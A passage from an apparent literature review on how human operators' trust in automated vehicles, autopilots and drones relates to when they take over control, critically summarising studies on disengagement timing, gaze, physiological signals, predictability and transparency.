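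Trust also tended to fall in the construction zones, although the car made no mistakes there. A harder situation may therefore lower an operator's trust while raising the amount of trust needed. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), people who received information presenting automated vehicles as risky trusted them less than a control group did. This is unsurprising, since the information was about the vehicles themselves. A construction zone or a gust of wind provides no direct evidence about the automation, but operators may still trust the automation less because of it.

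The amount of evidence a person needs before acting can also change within seconds. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, studied 64 drivers whose simulated car asked them to take over before a construction site. In their model, a driver acts when accumulated evidence of danger reaches a boundary. With the fitted values, that boundary falls by about two thirds in five seconds. Experienced drivers started with a boundary about 7% higher, so they needed slightly more evidence. The drivers were answering an alarm, and Sheng and colleagues built the falling boundary into the model, so the study is only a parallel to an operator who takes over unprompted.

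### When trust lags behind events

*Human Autonomy Teaming: Proposition of a New Model of Trust* (Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues, 2024) uses an analogy with magnetic hysteresis to explain why trust depends on more than the system's latest performance. Iron keeps some of its magnetism after the field that magnetised it weakens, so its state depends on its history as well as on the present field.

In the model, the operator compares what the system does with what they expected. Trust rises towards the calibrated level when the system meets expectations and falls towards distrust, in larger steps, when it disappoints. The longer trust stays at either end, the harder it is to change. An operator with years of well-founded trust in a system may disregard a fault that would alarm someone in their first week, and an operator who has distrusted it for years may disregard a run of successes.

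Because trust lags behind the system's performance, an operator may refuse to hand control back to a system that is working as well as it was when they were happy to leave it on. Suppose required trust stays at 0.50, each disappointment lowers the operator's trust by 0.15 and each success raises it by 0.04. An operator who starts at 0.70 takes over after two disappointments, when their trust has fallen to 0.40. Even if the fault disappears at once, they need to see three successes before their trust rises above 0.50 again.

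Unrein and colleagues don't set separate levels of trust for disengaging and re-engaging. In Gao and Lee's model, reluctance to switch means that an operator needs more trust to hand control back to the system than to leave it there. So a long delay before re-engagement could mean that trust is still low, or that it has recovered but not enough to overcome the reluctance.

The hysteresis model fits awkwardly with voluntary disengagement, because Unrein and colleagues assume that the operator has to keep working with the system even after they distrust it. Trust recovers through that continued contact, but a pilot who switches the autopilot off may see no further successes. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that trust rose when people let the robot succeed, but stayed level or fell slightly when they stepped in.

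Unrein and colleagues present no data of their own and rely on earlier research for the claim that people lose trust faster than they regain it. In Chen and colleagues' data, the people who trusted the robot most lost the most trust when it failed. This seems to contradict the idea that established trust is less affected by bad news, but these people had watched the robot handle five objects at most, so their trust had hardly had time to become established.

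## What timing and earlier behaviour show before a disengagement

An operator's trust may fall for some time before they take over, so a disengagement is often a late sign of lost trust. Earlier signs might come from the timing of disengagements, or from what operators do while the system is on, such as watching it more or checking its work.

### Four timings

A log that records who had control at each moment gives four timings, provided that someone also notes when faults occurred.

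| Timing | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | What it may suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first disengagement, with no fault | the operator engages the system | the operator first takes over | A short time suggests that trust was low from the start. |
| Delay after a fault | the fault begins | the operator takes over | A short delay suggests that the operator was ready to believe something was wrong. |
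| Interval between disengagements | the operator hands control back | the operator next takes over | Shrinking intervals suggest that trust is falling. |
| Time until re-engagement | the operator takes over | the operator hands control back | A long time suggests that trust fell and has not recovered. |

All four signs can have explanations other than the driver's level of trust. A driver who takes over two minutes into a faultless trip may distrust the car, or may be nearing a junction that it can't handle. Never taking over isn't proof of complete trust either, because the driver may have fallen asleep.

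The interval between disengagements should include only the time when the system is on. Suppose a pilot takes over from the autopilot at minute 10, flies by hand until minute 60, switches the autopilot back on, and takes over again at minute 65. The two disengagements are 55 minutes apart, but the autopilot was on for only five of those minutes. Counting all 55 would make the pilot look fairly content with the autopilot.

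Studies need to define the moment of disengagement, because drivers can start taking over before the automation switches off. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars that steered and controlled their speed under supervision. They then reviewed 6,206 takeovers that happened while the car was keeping to its lane or following another vehicle. When drivers took over by braking or steering, 65.6% of the time they began before the automation switched off. Timing drivers only by the automation's status would therefore make many of them look slower than they were.

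### Risk per minute

Many sessions end without a disengagement, and leaving them out badly distorts the timings. Suppose ten pilots each fly for 30 minutes. Four take over from the autopilot, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes, and the other six never do. The four recorded times average 12.5 minutes, but that average excludes the six pilots who were happiest with the autopilot.

A better measure is the risk per minute, which is the number of first disengagements divided by the total minutes operators had the system on before any disengagement. The four pilots who took over had it on for a total of 50 minutes, and the other six for 180. The risk is 4 ÷ 230, or about 1.7% per minute. Without the six, it would appear to be 4 ÷ 50, or 8%.

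The same method works when the system shuts itself down. The minutes before the shutdown count, but the shutdown doesn't count as a disengagement by the operator. The method works less well if the system tends to shut itself down just when the operator was about to take over, because the calculation then misses some of the moments when the operator was most likely to disengage.

The risk of disengaging can also change during a session. In an invented case, each operator has a 1% risk of disengaging per minute for the first half hour. After 30 minutes, 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, of operators still have the system on. The system then begins to behave erratically, and the risk rises to 5% per minute. After ten more minutes, 0.74 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 44%, still have it on.

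The rise in risk is the signal to look for because it comes before most of the disengagements. In the 31st minute, all 74 remaining operators are at higher risk of taking over, but only about four do. The other 70 look the same in the log as they did a minute earlier. If the risk stayed at 5% per minute, they would take over after another 20 minutes on average, so an observer who noticed the rise would have time to find out what was wrong.

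Detecting a rise in the risk of a takeover requires a lot of data. Among 100 operators, takeovers rise from just under one per minute to nearly four. If only ten operators had started, an observer would expect one takeover about every three minutes even after the rise, and could easily attribute the increase to chance. Nobody can observe the risk for a single operator on a single trip, so it has to be estimated from similar trips or from something else that changes with it.

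The group's risk of switching off the system can also change without any change in anyone's trust. Suppose half the operators always have a 4% risk per minute and the other half always have a 1% risk. The average starts at 2.5%, but the first half tend to switch it off sooner, so after 30 minutes the average among those still using it is about 1.9%. The departure of the operators who trusted the system least would make it look as if the group had come to trust it more.

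The risk may change within seconds as traffic changes. Wang and Zhou studied moments when a car under automatic control was closing on the vehicle ahead, and compared those when the driver took over with those when the driver left the automation on. They measured "looming", the closing speed divided by the remaining distance. A car closing at 5 metres per second has a looming of 0.2 per second at 25 metres and 0.1 per second at 50 metres.

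They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to simulate one second of human driving from the same starting point as the automated car. Drivers were more likely to take over when looming was greater in the automated car than in the simulation, or roughly, when the car approached more aggressively than a person would have.

Wang and Zhou fitted and tested their models on different drivers, so their predictions of real disengagements apply to new people. But the predictions depend on how the car was driving and include no measure of trust. Even a driver who generally trusts the car would brake if it got too close to a lorry.

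### Reacting to a fault

An operator who takes over quickly after a fault may have distrusted the system and been waiting for it to fail, or may equally have trusted it but watched it carefully, as the job required. The delay before a takeover is the time the operator needs to notice the fault, decide to take over and act. Distrust can shorten both noticing and deciding, whereas attentiveness mainly shortens noticing. A pilot whose hand is already over the switch will also act sooner, whatever the reason for keeping it there.

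Suppose two drivers each take control three seconds after their car starts to drift out of its lane. One was watching the road and waited to see whether the car would correct itself. The other was looking at a phone for the first 2.2 seconds and took control 0.8 seconds after looking up. The second driver gave the car less time to recover after noticing the drift, which might suggest less trust, or a bigger fright because the car had drifted further. A log would show the same delay for both drivers, but eye tracking could distinguish them.

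Reaction times also vary widely for reasons unrelated to trust. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers generally reacted faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were busy with something else. A half-second difference between two drivers is therefore weak evidence about their trust unless they faced the same fault in the same conditions.

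Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for signs of trust in reaction times from road tests, using reports that companies testing self-driving cars in California had filed for September 2014 to November 2015. Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times between the car's failure alert and the test driver taking control, which averaged about 0.83 seconds. Because the car started these shutdowns, the times measure how quickly drivers responded to an alarm, not how readily they would have switched the system off themselves.

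Reaction times rose slightly as each company's cars covered more miles, and Dixit and colleagues attribute this to growing trust. The correlations were only 0.161 for Google and 0.122 for Mercedes-Benz, so miles accounted for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times. The miles were also the company's total, so a driver hired in the last month of the study would count as highly experienced on their first day. Nobody measured the drivers' trust, and boredom could equally have slowed their reactions.

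In the same reports, drivers took over more often per mile in months with more system-initiated shutdowns per mile, with a correlation of 0.73. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to drivers trusting the car less after each shutdown. However, a month of testing on difficult roads could increase both rates without any change in trust.

Another problem is the difference between the companies' disengagement rates. Google had about 1.1 disengagements of all kinds per 1,000 miles, and Mercedes-Benz had about 980. If the calculation combined both companies' months, as it seems to have done, that gap alone could produce a high correlation. Google also reported only the takeovers it judged necessary for safety. There were 69, and its simulations indicated that 13 of them had prevented a collision. Its figures therefore exclude any takeovers by nervous drivers while the car was driving safely, which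 might have been the best evidence of distrust.

A simulator gives researchers more control over the fault. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 50 people who supervised a simulated self-driving car. A few minutes into each drive, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. Each person experienced this four times, in light and heavy traffic, with and without a visual warning to take over. Their trust in driving automation was lower after the experiment than before, and the warning affected their trust during the drives more than the traffic did.

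Correa-Jullian and colleagues based this analysis on questionnaires, so it doesn't show whether the people who lost the most trust took over sooner. Reaction times would be hard to interpret anyway, because anyone who had experienced the first failure had reason to watch for the next. The questionnaires also show that people can want to intervene in a system they trust. Before the drives, 74% agreed at least slightly that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, while 98% wanted to keep the authority to take over.

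### Estimating trust from brief interventions

Operators often correct a system briefly before they give up on it, if they ever do. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), which Xu developed with Gregory Dudek. OPTIMo uses such corrections to estimate trust every few seconds.

Xu recruited 21 robotics researchers to supervise a simulated drone that steered itself along roads, coastlines and other boundaries. They could push a stick to steer the drone themselves and release it to hand control back. They rated their trust after each of ten short sessions. During the sessions, they also pressed buttons to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

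OPTIMo works in two steps, which its fast version repeats every three seconds. It first adjusts its estimate of trust according to how well the drone is doing. In the fitted values Xu published for one participant, good performance raised trust by 0.0064 on a scale from 0 to 1. A new failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further three seconds of failure lowered it by 0.0089.

The second step uses what the operator did. For the same participant, the probability of an intervention was

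P = S(131.2 − 157.1 × T − 9887 × ΔT + 83.84 × r)

T is trust and ΔT is its change over the last three seconds. The variable r is 1 if the operator had another reason to steer, such as a new target for the drone, and 0 otherwise. The function S turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to 50%, large positive numbers to nearly 100%, and large negative numbers to nearly 0%.

Suppose trust is steady, there is no new target, and the model so far gives equal probability to trust levels of 0.8 and 0.9. At 0.8, the sum in brackets is 5.5 and the probability of an intervention is 99.6%. At 0.9, the sum is −10.2 and the probability is almost zero. If the participant intervenes, trust is almost certainly 0.8, and if they leave the drone alone, it is almost certainly 0.9. But if the drone was just due to change targets, an intervention is nearly certain at both levels, so it gives almost no information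 about trust.

For this participant, an intervention could occur at a trust level of 0.8, which most people would call high. A drop of just 0.004 in three seconds also made an intervention nearly certain, even when trust was otherwise at its maximum. In this model, an intervention can therefore indicate that trust has just fallen slightly while it is still high.

Xu fitted a separate model to each participant's first five sessions and tested it on their last five. The typical error in predicting trust ratings was 0.16 for the fast version and 0.12 for one that updated about once per session. However, the predictions had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings for only a third of participants. With only five test ratings per participant, significance was hard to reach.

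It is less clear how much of this accuracy came from the interventions. A version of Lee and Moray's time-series model, fitted to all participants together, had an error of 0.14 without using interventions, although it had extra information about the drone's performance. But the share of a session that participants spent intervening was strongly related to their trust rating at the end, while the drone's own record of its failures was only weakly related to that rating.

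OPTIMo needs data from each operator before it can estimate that operator's trust, and an earlier experiment gave Xu good reason to design it that way. In that experiment, Xu tested a simpler model on people whose data had not been used to fit it. The model predicted how much their trust would change over a session, on a scale from −1 to 1, and Xu expected 95% of its errors to fall within 0.37 either way, which is a wide margin. People's backgrounds and attitudes were also more closely related to changes in their trust than anything the drone had done.

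The drone task also produced far more evidence than most real tasks would. Participants intervened about every 15 seconds by pushing a stick. A pilot who disengages the autopilot twice in a flight gives such a model very little data. Xu tested OPTIMo on trust ratings and on these brief interventions. In 72% of the three-second periods, it correctly predicted whether the participant whose values were published would intervene. The experiment didn't address whether a run of small corrections predicts that an operator will switch a system off for good.

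Xu later built robots that slowed down and steered more smoothly when the operator's estimated trust fell. One purpose was to look hesitant, so that the operator would step in and help. This may be sensible design, but it changes what an intervention means, because the operator may be responding to the robot's signal for help.

### Looking at the system

In the experiments that Patton reviewed, people who trusted automation more tended to look at it less. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, a NASA-supported analysis of three experiments. People who reported more trust in the automation's performance looked less at the task it was helping them monitor. Trust based on how the automation worked, or on why its designers had built it, was not linked to looking less.

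If that result holds generally, an operator who starts looking at a system more often could be doubting how well it performs. Looking would be a less useful sign of other losses of trust. For example, a pilot who learns that the manufacturer concealed a design change may trust the autopilot less without looking at it more often.

Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 people do a tracking task over three sessions while monitoring a simulated system, with help from a signalling aid that was 70% reliable. Over time, their trust in the aid's performance rose and they looked less at the monitoring task. Growing trust could explain why they looked less, but so could practice, since people learn how often they need to look. The group trend also doesn't show that the people whose trust rose most were the ones who looked away most.

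The layout determines which glances count as looking at the system. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, a simulator study of 34 drivers, found that those with higher trust looked at displays inside the car more often and for longer, and were quicker to look at a tablet. A researcher who treated every glance at a screen as a check on the automation would get the relation between trust and monitoring backwards, because a driver looking at a tablet isn't watching the road.

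Designers can also direct people's gaze. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), participants did combat tasks in an aircraft that autonomous agents appeared to fly. They performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload when a system helped them divide their attention. A pilot using such a system might look at the autonomy because the system prompted it, so frequent looking would be weaker evidence of distrust.

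These four studies compare gaze with what people said about their trust. They don't test whether gaze changes before a disengagement, and a relation found across a group isn't enough to make predictions about a new operator. Gaze is still one of the more practical early signs, because a camera can record it without interrupting the operator.

### Checking the system's work

Operators can also check a system's output directly. In an experiment reported in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), 12 people supervised a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. They could open any classification, inspect the images, and agree or disagree, or they could ignore it and work on a second task. The system was right 67% or 84% of the time, depending on the session.

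Participants rated their trust every 45 seconds, giving 2,304 ratings. Rindfuss and colleagues predicted these from the participants' behaviour, their backgrounds and six kinds of sensor, which recorded the heart, breathing, sweating, eye movements, and the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen. The statistical procedure kept 11 of the 16 measures of behaviour and task conditions, but only 35 of the 125 measures of the brain's electrical activity. The 11 included the share of classifications that participants reviewed and the time they spent on them. Tracking how participants check classifications therefore seems useful for the effort it takes, although the number of measures kept doesn't show how much each improved the predictions.

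On trials left out of the fitting, the model accounted for about 64% of the variation in trust ratings, with a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. But these trials came from the same people and sessions as the trials used to fit it. Some participants nearly always gave high ratings and others low ones, and the model included their age and personality scores. Part of its accuracy may therefore have come from predicting each person's usual rating, which wouldn't help detect a fall in trust.

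When Rindfuss and colleagues tested the model on people whose data they had left out completely, its predictions got worse. They were also less accurate for participants whose trust swung sharply, who may be the operators whose disengagements are hardest to predict. Participants could reject a classification but had no occasion to switch the system off, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about disengagement.

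Checking may become more informative after something has gone wrong. In *Behave Yourself! Behavioral Indicators of Trust in Human-Agent Teams*, Carmody, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that after a significant event in a mission, changes in people's stated trust were associated with behaviours that compensated for the agent's perceived shortcomings. An operator who starts redoing part of a system's work may be on the way to switching it off, or may have found a way of working that lets them keep it on.

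### Physiological signals

Heart rate, pupil size and brain activity are attractive as early signs because they change continuously and the operator doesn't have to do anything. But they also respond to effort, fear and fatigue, so the effect of trust is difficult to isolate.

Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, examined about 300 physiological and behavioural variables from US soldiers in a vehicle simulator. Heart rate, breathing rate, variation in pupil size and some patterns of brain activity were among those that correlated with the soldiers' trust in the autonomous systems. However, about 15 of 300 variables would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance even if none were related to trust. The soldiers completed the trust questionnaires after each session, so the correlations can't show whether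 a signal changed before trust did. Crowell and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and plan to vary trust deliberately in later studies.

In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference* (Bales, Hayman and colleagues, 2025), ten students supervised a simulated robot arm that placed coloured cubes on a rack, in a scenario set aboard the International Space Station. The arm was accurate either 90% or 30% of the time. The students moved a slider whenever their trust changed, while 62 electrodes recorded electrical activity across the scalp, a technique called EEG.

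Most earlier work used the strength of the signal in each brain region. Bales and colleagues also measured how closely synchronized the signals from different regions were. For all ten students, these measures from the frontal and central regions predicted trust ratings better than signal strength did. The improvement ranged from about 1% for one student to more than 50% for another.

Each model was fitted and tested on data from one student. Bales and colleagues chose the test points at random from the whole experiment, so many probably came shortly before or after points used for fitting, when both trust and brain activity would have been similar. Two students also gave fewer than 80 trust reports, which is few for a model with 30 predictors. The models did worst for students who reported larger and faster changes in trust, much as in the satellite experiment.

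Bales and colleagues think that brain activity might change before behaviour does, which would make it an earlier sign than gaze or checking. Testing this would mean letting people switch the robot off and seeing whether their trust, as estimated from the electrodes, fell beforehand. The estimate would need to fall further than it did at equally difficult moments when they left the robot on, because otherwise it might reflect only the difficulty.

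## Perceived predictability

Some operators watch a system closely, or take over from it, because they can't tell what it will do next. Schuff and Adel measure perceived predictability with a questionnaire in which users rate six statements from 1 to 7. The score is the average rating.

A system can seem unpredictable because the user hasn't seen enough of it yet or because it behaves inconsistently, and the questionnaire covers both. A new driver may find a consistent car hard to predict, but a few weeks of driving will change that. Experience doesn't help with a random process such as a coin toss. When Schuff and Adel tested the questionnaire on 200 people, ratings for the two kinds of statement correlated at 0.88, so a single score is usually enough.

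Predictability is easy to confuse with competence, dependability and reliability. Muir and Moray asked about each separately in a questionnaire for operators of a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, and Jieun Lee (2020) used the same questions in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. The table paraphrases the questions and applies them to an imaginary pump that always delivers exactly 10% more than the operator requests.

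| Quality | Question about the pump | The pump that always delivers 10% too much |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Does it do its job properly? | No |
| Predictability | Can you tell from moment to moment what it will do? | Yes, once you know about the error |
| Dependability | Can you count on it to do its job? | Only if you can allow for the error |
| Reliability over time | Does it respond in the same way to the same circumstances? | Yes |

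In most experiments, "reliability" means how often a system works correctly. The pump in the table never works correctly, so its reliability in that sense is zero, although its behaviour is perfectly predictable.

### Two systems that fail equally often

Suppose the self-steering systems in two cars each fail on 10 of every 100 trips. The first fails only on the 10 trips with heavy rain, while the second fails on 10 trips at random.

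Once the first driver has worked out the pattern, they switch the system off whenever heavy rain begins. They also switch it off on four trips when a light shower looks likely to get worse. All 14 disengagements are planned, and the system never fails while it is on. The driver's trust stays high in dry weather and low in heavy rain.

The second driver can't plan this way because every trip carries the same 10% risk. They watch the system constantly and take over at irregular times. They disengage it 12 times, after each of the ten failures and after two harmless wobbles. Someone who only counted disengagements would conclude that the first driver trusted their car less.

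It is more useful to count disengagements that come before any fault separately from those that come after one. The first driver's 14 disengagements all came before a fault, while the second driver's 12 all came after a real or apparent one. Earlier, when still learning about the rain, the first driver would also have disengaged after faults. A driver who shifts from disengaging after faults to disengaging before them is probably getting to know the system, even if the total number of disengagements stays the same or rises.

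The amount of trust a trip requires also affects which car's driver disengages the system more often. Suppose each driver's trust equals the probability they assign to the system completing the trip. The first driver's trust is 1 in dry weather and 0 in heavy rain, while the second driver's is 0.9 in all weather. If a trip requires trust of 0.8, the second driver starts every trip with the system on. If the trip requires 0.95, the second driver never switches the system on, and so never disengages it, while the first driver still uses it on every dry trip.

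### Consistent and random errors

*Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) compared agents that were equally accurate but made different kinds of error. Thirty people played a video game in which they defended cities from missiles while a software agent aimed the gun. Only the players could fire, and they could take over the aiming at any time. One agent tended to miss in the same direction, such as above and to the right of the target, while another missed in random directions. Working alone, each agent hit about 70% of the missiles.

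Players gave the consistent agent an average trust rating of 7.82 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 6.28 for the random one. They also took over the aiming for 5.3 seconds of each 90-second round with the consistent agent, compared with 10.6 seconds with the random one.

Consistency did not increase trust in a poor agent. Daronnat and colleagues also tested a consistent agent and a random one that each hit only about 30% of the missiles on their own. Players rated both at about 2.2, and did the aiming themselves for 24 to 28 seconds per round, about as long as when they had no agent. Predictability may therefore matter only when a system is good enough to be worth keeping on.

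Even for the better pair, predictability may not have increased trust directly. Players destroyed 82% of the missiles with the consistent agent but only 72% with the random one, probably because they could allow for an error they knew about. They may have trusted the consistent agent more because they did better with it.

Across all the agents, the time players spent in control correlated with their trust at −0.80, far stronger than Patton's average of 0.15 for trust and dependence. But Daronnat and colleagues included one flawless agent and two that missed most of their targets, so the correlation mainly shows that people trusted the good agents and overrode the bad ones. It is much weaker evidence of whether takeovers track differences in trust in a single system.

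In Jieun Lee's driving simulator study, 56 people rode in a partly automated car that handed back control once, either in sudden fog or because of a malfunction with no visible cause. Half of them had read beforehand that fog or a broken sensor could make this happen. Afterwards, trust averaged 65 out of 100 in the fog group and 59 in the malfunction group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The advance information made no significant difference to trust either. After one more drive without a fault, both groups averaged 68.

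*The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) reports two simulator experiments on malfunctions and handovers. According to Jieun Lee's summary, trust dipped just after the event and then went on rising. These results don't rule out that predictable failures are better than random ones, because nobody can learn a pattern from one failure. The system also initiated the handovers, so they weren't cases of the driver switching it off.

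### Muir's model of how trust grows

In 1994, Muir proposed that trust in a machine begins with predictability. The idea came from research by Rempel and colleagues on the three stages in which trust grows in close relationships. People first notice that their partner behaves consistently. They then conclude that the partner is dependable, a judgement about character rather than particular acts. Finally, they develop faith that the partner will continue to care for them in situations the couple have never faced.

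Muir applied the same stages to machines. An operator first sees that a pump responds consistently to requests, later relies on the pump as a whole, and eventually expects it to cope with conditions they have never seen it handle. If the model is right, unexpected behaviour should reduce trust most in the early stages, when trust depends mainly on the machine's consistency.

Muir and Moray tested the model in two experiments with the simulated plant, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). According to Jieun Lee, who set out to replicate the work, the participants were six male engineering students. The students could run the pump by hand or leave it in automatic mode. Depending on the condition, the pump delivered the amount the operator requested or was off by a constant or random amount. The flow rate display could be wrong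 in the same ways.

Operators trusted the accurate pump most, the pump with a constant error less, and the pump with a random error least. Their trust grew with use if the pump was accurate or had a constant error, but not if the error was random. They apparently got used to an error they could predict.

The three stages appeared in reverse order. The best predictor of overall trust was at first the rating of faith, then dependability, and finally predictability.

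Perceived competence was the main basis of trust. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's performance. Distrust in one function of a component also spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. An operator who noticed the pump's display giving false readings might therefore also doubt the pump's control of the flow, but still trust a separate valve.

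### The replications

*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) reports Jieun Lee's replication of the experiment with 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. Lee analysed data from nine of them, because the other three let the plant run dry. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at all four points, from the operators' first use of the automatic pump to the main experiment.

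A second replication used 12 engineering students, six of them women, to match the original operators' background more closely. Two students also let the plant fail, leaving ten. Dependability was again the best predictor at three of the four points, but faith was best after the last training session. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, report two experiments with the plant, the second also with engineering students, and conclude that dependability comes first and that predictability and faith matter later. Jieun Lee's account of the second replication draws partly on their work, so these publications shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

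The replications are fairly good evidence against both Muir's original order and its reverse, but weaker evidence that predictability matters less than dependability. Asking whether you can count on a pump to do its job is very close to asking whether you trust it, so the two answers were bound to agree. In the first replication, dependability ratings accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in overall trust, which is suspiciously high for two separate attitudes. Predictability ratings accounted for 42% to 83%, and at two of the four points they were so closely related to the dependability ratings that the analysis could hardly separate the two.

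Predictability may also affect trust through dependability. A driver whose car fails only in heavy rain can depend on it in dry weather because its failures are predictable. An analysis that selects only the single best predictor of trust would attribute the whole effect to dependability.

The display errors give more direct evidence on predictability. In the first replication, trust averaged 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate, 79 when it was always 10% too high, and 75 when its errors were random. Only the difference between the accurate and random displays was reported as significant. In the second, random display errors lowered trust in the pump's *control* to 69, compared with 81 for an accurate display and 79 for a constant error. This resembles Muir and Moray's earlier finding that distrust spread from one function of a component to another.

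Errors in the pump itself had no significant effect on overall trust in either replication. However, the constant error was 10%, while the random error had a standard deviation of only 2%, so a typical random error was about a sixth the size of the constant one. Operators may have disliked the random error for being unpredictable but barely noticed it because it was small. A fair comparison would make the two errors equally large on average.

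Operators in both replications also left the pump in automatic mode for much more of the time, 64% in the first and 27% in the second, compared with 12% in 1996. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the original experiments, and that the new operators may have lacked self-confidence. In the second replication, nine of the 12 operators said after first using the automatic pump that they had no confidence in understanding it completely. The original operators could also earn a bonus, which gave them more to lose if the automatic pump did badly.

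These percentages describe very few people, many of whom had strong preferences. Of the nine operators in the first replication, three used only automatic control and three used only manual control. Both groups used the same simulated plant, and a few people with different habits could account for much of the gap between 64% and 27%. How much a small group used automatic control is therefore poor evidence of how predictable or trustworthy its members found the machine.

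### Automation surprise

An automation surprise is an action by an automatic system that its user didn't expect. A common cause is a mode error, in which the user believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. The designers may have intended the action, as with the safe dip of the nose after take-off in Ribbit's aircraft, but a pilot who doesn't know this may take over.

Such a disengagement could mean that the surprise lowered the pilot's trust, or only that the pilot had a wrong idea of how the autopilot works. Often both are true, because the wrong idea is what makes the surprise lower trust. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 5% chance that the autopilot is faulty. They believe that a faulty autopilot would dip the nose on half of all take-offs, and a working one on only 1%. When the nose dips, the chance of a fault becomes

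0.05 × 0.5 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.72

The pilot now thinks the autopilot is probably faulty and switches it off. If they had known that a working autopilot also dips the nose on half of all take-offs, the dip would have left their estimate of the chance of a fault at 5%. The pilot's loss of trust is real, and reasonable given what they believed, but the autopilot's behaviour did not justify it.

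A pilot who later learns that the dip is normal should go back to thinking a fault is unlikely, but their trust may not recover fully. They have found out that they knew the autopilot less well than they thought, and may wonder what else it does that they don't know about. In that case, their opinion of its competence would recover while its perceived predictability stayed low.

Muir and Moray found that even harmless signs of incompetence reduced trust, which suggests that harmless surprises can too. But the pump and its display were making errors, whereas an autopilot that dips the nose by design is working correctly. A closer test would show operators a correct but unexpected action, ask how much they trusted the system, then tell them the action was normal and ask again.

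Pilots' expectations come partly from how they fly themselves. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), which reviews research on trust in aircraft automation, reports that pilots valued automation whose behaviour was familiar and matched their training and how they flew by hand. A system that flies well but differently from a human pilot may therefore surprise pilots more than one that flies less well but more like they do. A safe but unexpected manoeuvre can look like a mistake to a pilot, and one pilot in the reviewed research said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch a system off.

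People may also not realise that they can't predict a system until it surprises them. In a second experiment with 200 people, Schuff and Adel showed each person 20 restaurant reviews that a simple program had labelled as positive or negative, then asked them to predict its labels for new reviews. When Schuff and Adel added random noise to the program, people's predictions got worse, but they felt just as able to predict it. Perceived predictability correlated with trust at 0.56 but with the accuracy of people's predictions at only 0.05. The groups with added noise had just 25 people each, so the experiment could have missed a small drop in perceived predictability.

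Schuff and Adel suspect that people relied on their own opinion of each review and assumed the program would agree. In their earlier experiment, the system sorted coloured shapes into two arbitrary classes, so people had no opinion to rely on, and they did notice when the system was less predictable. Driving is more like judging reviews, because drivers know how they would take a corner and may expect the car to take it the same way until it does something else.

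If a pilot who was surprised by the autopilot at take-off starts switching it off in cruise too, they have probably lost trust in it more generally. If the pilot keeps using it at take-off, disengagements caused by surprise should become rarer as the pilot gets to know it. If these disengagements don't become rarer, the autopilot may be inconsistent, in which case more experience won't make it easier to predict.

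## Perceived transparency

Operators slowly learn to predict what a system will do by watching it work. A display or spoken message that gives the system's next action and the reason for it can speed up this learning. Whether this makes operators less likely to switch the system off depends on what they learn, since the information may show that the system is about to fail.

### Three levels of information

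Jessie Chen and colleagues, who study how soldiers work with autonomous systems, proposed in 2014 that a system can be transparent at three levels. The table applies their model to a car that slows down behind a stopped lorry.

| Level | What the operator can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's goal, state and current action | The car is slowing to 20 km/h. |
| 2 | Its reasons | A lorry is blocking the lane. |
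| 3 | The expected result and how uncertain it is | The next lane will probably be clear in ten seconds (80% likely). |

Third-level information is the most useful for deciding whether to take over, because it concerns what happens next. The chevrons that warn an F-16 pilot of an approaching automatic pull-up are one example.

The first two levels can affect drivers differently. In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) summarise a study by Koo and colleagues that compared messages about what a car was doing with messages about why. People drove most safely when they heard both and least safely when they heard only what the car was doing, but they felt best about the car when they heard only the reasons.

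All three levels describe what a system displays, but operators may not take it in, or may feel that they understand the system without trusting it more. In a study by Körber and colleagues (also summarised by Du and colleagues), a car asked drivers to take over and then explained why. Drivers felt that they understood the system better, but their trust did not rise significantly. Most experiments on transparency vary the display and then measure trust or behaviour, without asking people how transparent the system seemed.

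### How information can prevent or prompt a disengagement

Information that makes a system's next action predictable can keep an operator from switching it off. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that changes course to avoid a collision without informing its operator. The operator may take over because the change looks like a mistake. A short message beforehand could remove the reason to take over.

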